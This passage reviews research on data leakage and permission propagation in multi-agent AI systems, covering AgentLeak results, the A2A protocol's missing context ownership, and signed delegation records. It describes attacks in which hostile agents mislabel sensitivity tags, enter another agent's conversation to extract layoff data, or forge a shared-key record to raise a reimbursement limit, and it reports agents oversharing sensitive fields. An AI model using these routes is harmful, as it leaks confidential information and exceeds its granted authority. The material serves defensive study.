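Splitting the work reduced leaks in the final output, but the agents shared a great deal with each other. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, an internal channel leaked but the final output did not. *AgentLeak* describes this figure as the share of violations that an audit of outputs would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Such an audit would miss about 61% of the runs with a leak (41.7 / 68.9).

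Attacks made little difference to how often messages leaked, which happened in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind. The choice of model mattered much more. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, messages leaked in 28.1% of runs and final outputs in 3.3%, compared with 96.2% and 47.5% with Mistral Large. All five models are now old, so current rates could be quite different.

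The measure is also strict, because it counts any sensitive field shared that the task didn't require, even when the only recipient was the other agent in the same system. The rates therefore show how often agents shared more than necessary, not how often an outsider learned a secret. Unnecessary sharing still matters because it puts the layoffs in a memory where a briefing agent can later find them.

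Every run with a leak in memory also had one in a message or the final output, which suggests that checking messages before anyone saves them would prevent many leaks into memory. A check on the final output comes too late for that. In a smaller test without attackers, an output filter cut output leaks from 48% to 1% of runs but left internal leaks at 31%. Instructing the agents to respect privacy lowered output leaks to 19% but internal leaks only to 29%.

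Rewording makes leaks harder to detect later. Of 226 leaks analyzed, 184 were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnosis code. In a separate test, searching for known markers and fixed formats found only 18% of the leaks. Adding a language model raised this to 93%. Because a summary is likely to contain mostly paraphrases, a simple filter may fail on it even if it worked on the original note.

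The researchers then built a filter for the internal channels and tried it on 120 scenarios. It lowered internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. *AgentLeak* attributes the loss to blanket redaction, but the filter removed only the fields that a scenario's rules didn't permit on that channel. In 50 other scenarios, the settings stopped agents from sharing any sensitive information, and the agents completed just 35% to 65% of their tasks. A filter therefore has to identify the few sensitive facts that a task requires and let them through.

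### Permissions along a chain of agents

The briefing agent's permission to read the note doesn't mean it may use the note for the scheduling agent. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) uses the term "authorization propagation" for the general problem of keeping permissions valid while agents delegate tasks, retrieve data and combine results. Tallam argues that the problem would remain even if nobody could trick an agent with hidden instructions, and divides it into three parts.

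One part of the problem is delegation through several agents. Suppose the scheduling agent asks the briefing agent for news about the spring, and the briefing agent asks the personnel agent. If the personnel agent considers only its immediate caller, it checks the layoff plan against the briefing agent's clearance of 3 and releases it. The scheduling agent can then get the plan through the briefing agent without having that clearance itself.

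Tallam's requirements include that authority must not grow along the chain, and that the permission of whoever started it is necessary but not sufficient. With numbered levels, a simple rule meets both:

effective clearance = min(clearances of all agents in the chain)

In this case, min(1, 3) = 1, so the layoff plan stays restricted. To apply the rule, the personnel agent needs to know who started the chain, but the request it receives might identify only the briefing agent.

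A summary can also reveal restricted information by combining permitted facts, such as the staff list and the April seating plan. A briefing agent that reads both might write that six people have no desk from April. The summary would be labeled level 1, like its sources, but it would reveal the layoffs. Without the summary, the scheduling agent would at least have had to get both documents and compare them.

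Tallam regards this as unsolved in general. A system can still record which sources contributed to each result and forbid particular combinations in advance, but someone has to foresee that combining the staff list with the seating plan is dangerous.

Finally, permissions can expire. Suppose the head of personnel lets a lawyer's agent see the layoff plan, then withdraws the permission an hour later, while the agent is still working. The system could check permission when the work starts, each time the agent opens a document, or before it delivers the result. Checking only at the start lets the agent continue after the withdrawal. Checking each time it opens a document may stop the work halfway, and checking only before delivery may waste all the work.

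Permissions with a time limit work better for people than for fast programs. If an agent performs 20 operations a second and its permission lasts 60 seconds, it could perform up to 1,200 operations after someone withdraws the permission. If the permission instead allows ten uses before the agent must renew it, the agent can perform at most ten, however fast it runs. Tallam cites an analysis by Vladyslav Parakhin that makes this argument and recommends counting uses.

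Neither method retrieves what an agent has already copied. If someone discovers that the briefing agent should never have read the note, the system has to find the briefing and everything that other agents wrote using it. Tallam therefore requires a record that connects every result to the data used to produce it.

In Tallam's main example, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities, but the agent that gathers documents has no access to a memo about one of them. The system may give the analyst a partial summary but must not present it as complete. The scheduling agent can't follow that advice without compromising secrecy, because a notice that staffing information is missing would itself be a hint. The right choice depends on whether it would do more harm to give that hint or to let the recipient think the answer is complete.

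Tallam proposes requirements rather than a tested system. The evidence comes from three faults in one company's platform, none of which involved an attacker. In one, the software failed to restrict a user's session to a workspace and let the user continue with broader access. In another, it reported that it had applied such a restriction when it had not. The third was a gap in verifying extensions. Tallam acknowledges that three cases from a single system don't prove the general argument, though they do show how easily a permission can widen unintentionally.

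### Checking the whole route first

If the system knows in advance where information will go, it can check every planned recipient before it releases anything. Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, built a defense on this idea. It uses a task graph, a map of which agents will pass work to which others. Before an item leaves memory, a language model judges whether it may travel along each link that it could reach. In simplified notation:

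release(*m*, *P*) = ok(*m*, *e*₁) ∧ … ∧ ok(*m*, *e*ₙ)

- *m* is one item of information, such as the layoff date.
- *P* is the planned route, made up of the links *e*₁ to *e*ₙ.
- ok(*m*, *e*) is true if the item may pass along link *e*, given the recipient's task and what the recipient has already received.

The record of past disclosures matters because restricted content spread over several messages can also pass checks that consider one message at a time.

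The defense has two modes. Suppose the head of personnel's agent is supposed to read the note and then pass a briefing to the scheduling agent. In the stricter mode, the layoff date never leaves memory because the scheduling agent isn't allowed to see it, so even the head of personnel's agent, which has clearance, doesn't get it. In the other mode, the system gives the date to the head of personnel's agent and puts a filter on the link to the scheduling agent. The filter looks for the date and removes it, or blocks the message if it can't separate the date safely.

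To test the defense, Wu and colleagues built MAPLE-Bench, a set of 144 invented cases from healthcare, finance, personnel work and everyday life. Each case has a final recipient and four working agents, one or two of which an attacker controls. The memory has 30 items, and the agents need seven of them to answer five multiple-choice questions. The table gives averages for agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge.

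| Method | Unauthorized disclosures | Forbidden items seen by the attacker's agents | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15.84 | 2.90 | 81.0% |
| Check when an item leaves memory | 10.47 | 1.58 | 83.3% |
| Check at every transfer | 6.11 | 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Whole route, filter at the boundary | 1.49 | 0.35 | 80.0% |
| Whole route, block at the source | 0.62 | 0.16 | 77.9% |

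Checking items only when they left memory prevented about a third of the disclosures. Most of the rest occurred when agents passed items on. Checking the whole route prevented over 90%, but lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points compared with no protection.

Checking every transfer probably did so much worse largely because the judge makes mistakes. A perfect judge would stop each forbidden item at the last link, but a fallible one can miss an item that has been reworded in a message. Later checks can't miss an item that never leaves memory. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

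How much accuracy falls depends on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both agent and judge, accuracy fell from 81.0% without protection to 68.4% with the filter and 62.2% with blocking at the source. With GPT-5.6 Luna in both roles, it fell from 94.7% to 92.2% with the filter and 88.1% with blocking at the source. Judging the routes also took 133,000 to 145,000 tokens per run on average.

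The defense works best for routine tasks, because the task graph must stay fixed while the agents work. The system blocks any message that the plan doesn't include, so if the briefing agent needed to consult facilities halfway through, it couldn't. The benchmark also supplies the memory as separate items, but the personnel agent's note mixes three topics, so the system would first have to divide it correctly. And when an item has already left memory, the filter on the next link has to recognize it in free text, which presents the same difficulties as it does for other detectors.

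### What the Agent2Agent protocol checks

Wu and colleagues' defense assumes that one system controls the memory and all the messages. Agents from different companies need a shared standard instead. One such standard is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs. It specifies how one agent finds another, proves its own identity, gives the other agent a task and receives the result.

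The A2A project's guide for companies treats agents as ordinary web applications, so that a company can use its existing security tools. Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, an unofficial copy of the guide, explains that a company can let a client use only some of an agent's skills, which are advertised abilities such as answering questions about the calendar. The protocol also requires a server to return only tasks that the caller is allowed to see, according to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*.

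None of this controls what an answer contains, so the personnel agent could still mention the layoffs when the scheduling agent uses its calendar skill. Under the guide, the agent that holds sensitive data is responsible for controlling access to it, and developers should be aware of how sensitive the data are.

A2A has no dedicated field for sensitivity. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, a message consists of one or more parts, each with its content, an optional file name, a media type such as plain text, and optional metadata. The metadata can hold anything, so two companies could agree to record sensitivity levels there. The personnel agent could then put the hours in a part marked level 1 and the layoffs in another marked level 3, and a simple program could remove the second part before delivery.

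Such an agreement would be an extension to the protocol. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes A2A's rule that agents must treat extension data from an outside party as untrusted input. A hostile agent could mark the layoffs as level 1, so the recipient's system can't rely on the mark without a separate reason to trust whoever made it. A2A also doesn't divide text into parts itself, so if the personnel agent writes one paragraph on all three topics, A2A carries it as one part.

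### Conversations without an owner

A2A groups related tasks and messages into a context, which works as the memory of a conversation. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that the protocol's permission rules cover tasks but not contexts. A task belongs to the client that created it, while a context has an identifier but no owner. The protocol also lets a client start a new task in an existing context.

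Suppose the head of personnel's agent has discussed the holidays and the layoffs with the personnel agent. If the scheduling agent learns the identifier of that conversation, it can start its own task there and ask about the holidays. It owns the new task, so it passes the check on tasks. But the personnel agent has the earlier conversation, including the layoffs, in its context when it writes its answer. A developer can add a check on who may enter the conversation, but A2A doesn't require one.

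Lotfi and colleagues reached this result by turning the written specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then looking for harmful sequences that break no rule. Their automated process accepted 16 candidate weaknesses. They reviewed these by hand, confirming 11, rejecting four and finding one duplicate. They examined the protocol, not particular products, so the finding doesn't show how many real systems lack the check. They propose that servers tie each context to its creator and reject anyone the creator hasn't authorized. They reported this weakness to the A2A maintainers, who are working with them on a fix.

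They also reported a weakness in how A2A handles delegation. The protocol identifies each agent's immediate caller, but not whoever began the chain. The personnel agent would be able to identify the briefing agent but not the scheduling agent that made the original request, so it couldn't apply the rule of the lowest clearance.

The same gap affects requests for approval. An agent can pause a task to ask for authorization, and AGNTCY gives the example of an agent that needs approval to restart a payment system. When such a request passes back through several agents, the person who receives it may be unable to tell which agent made it or why. The head of personnel could approve a request that seems to come from a trusted assistant and unknowingly release the layoff plan to someone further along the chain.

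Developers can add the missing history themselves. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* tested one way to do this with a medical reimbursement request that went from a client through a patient agent and a hospital agent to an insurance agent. Each agent signed its own request and attached a protected record of what was originally authorized, such as the maximum amount. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, and the checks took about 5 milliseconds in a typical run.

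The exception was a test of one component on its own. The researchers altered what the patient agent passed to the hospital agent, adding permission to approve the reimbursement. The component accepted the change because it checked only that the right agents appeared in the right order, not whether any agent had passed on more authority than it had received.

In a separate experiment, the hospital agent received the secret key that protected the record. The participants shared this key, and anyone who could use it to verify a record could also use it to create one. The hospital agent raised the maximum from €120 to €9,000, and the altered record passed every check. Passing the checks showed only that a member of the group had written the record, not that the amount was still the one originally authorized.

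The study suggests two stronger designs: keeping the originator's signature on the record, or using permissions that each agent can narrow but never widen. With either, the personnel agent could attach a limit such as "for the head of personnel only" that the briefing agent couldn't loosen. The system would still have to keep that limit attached to the right sentences while agents saved and summarized the note. The experiment followed one request along a fixed path and didn't test this.
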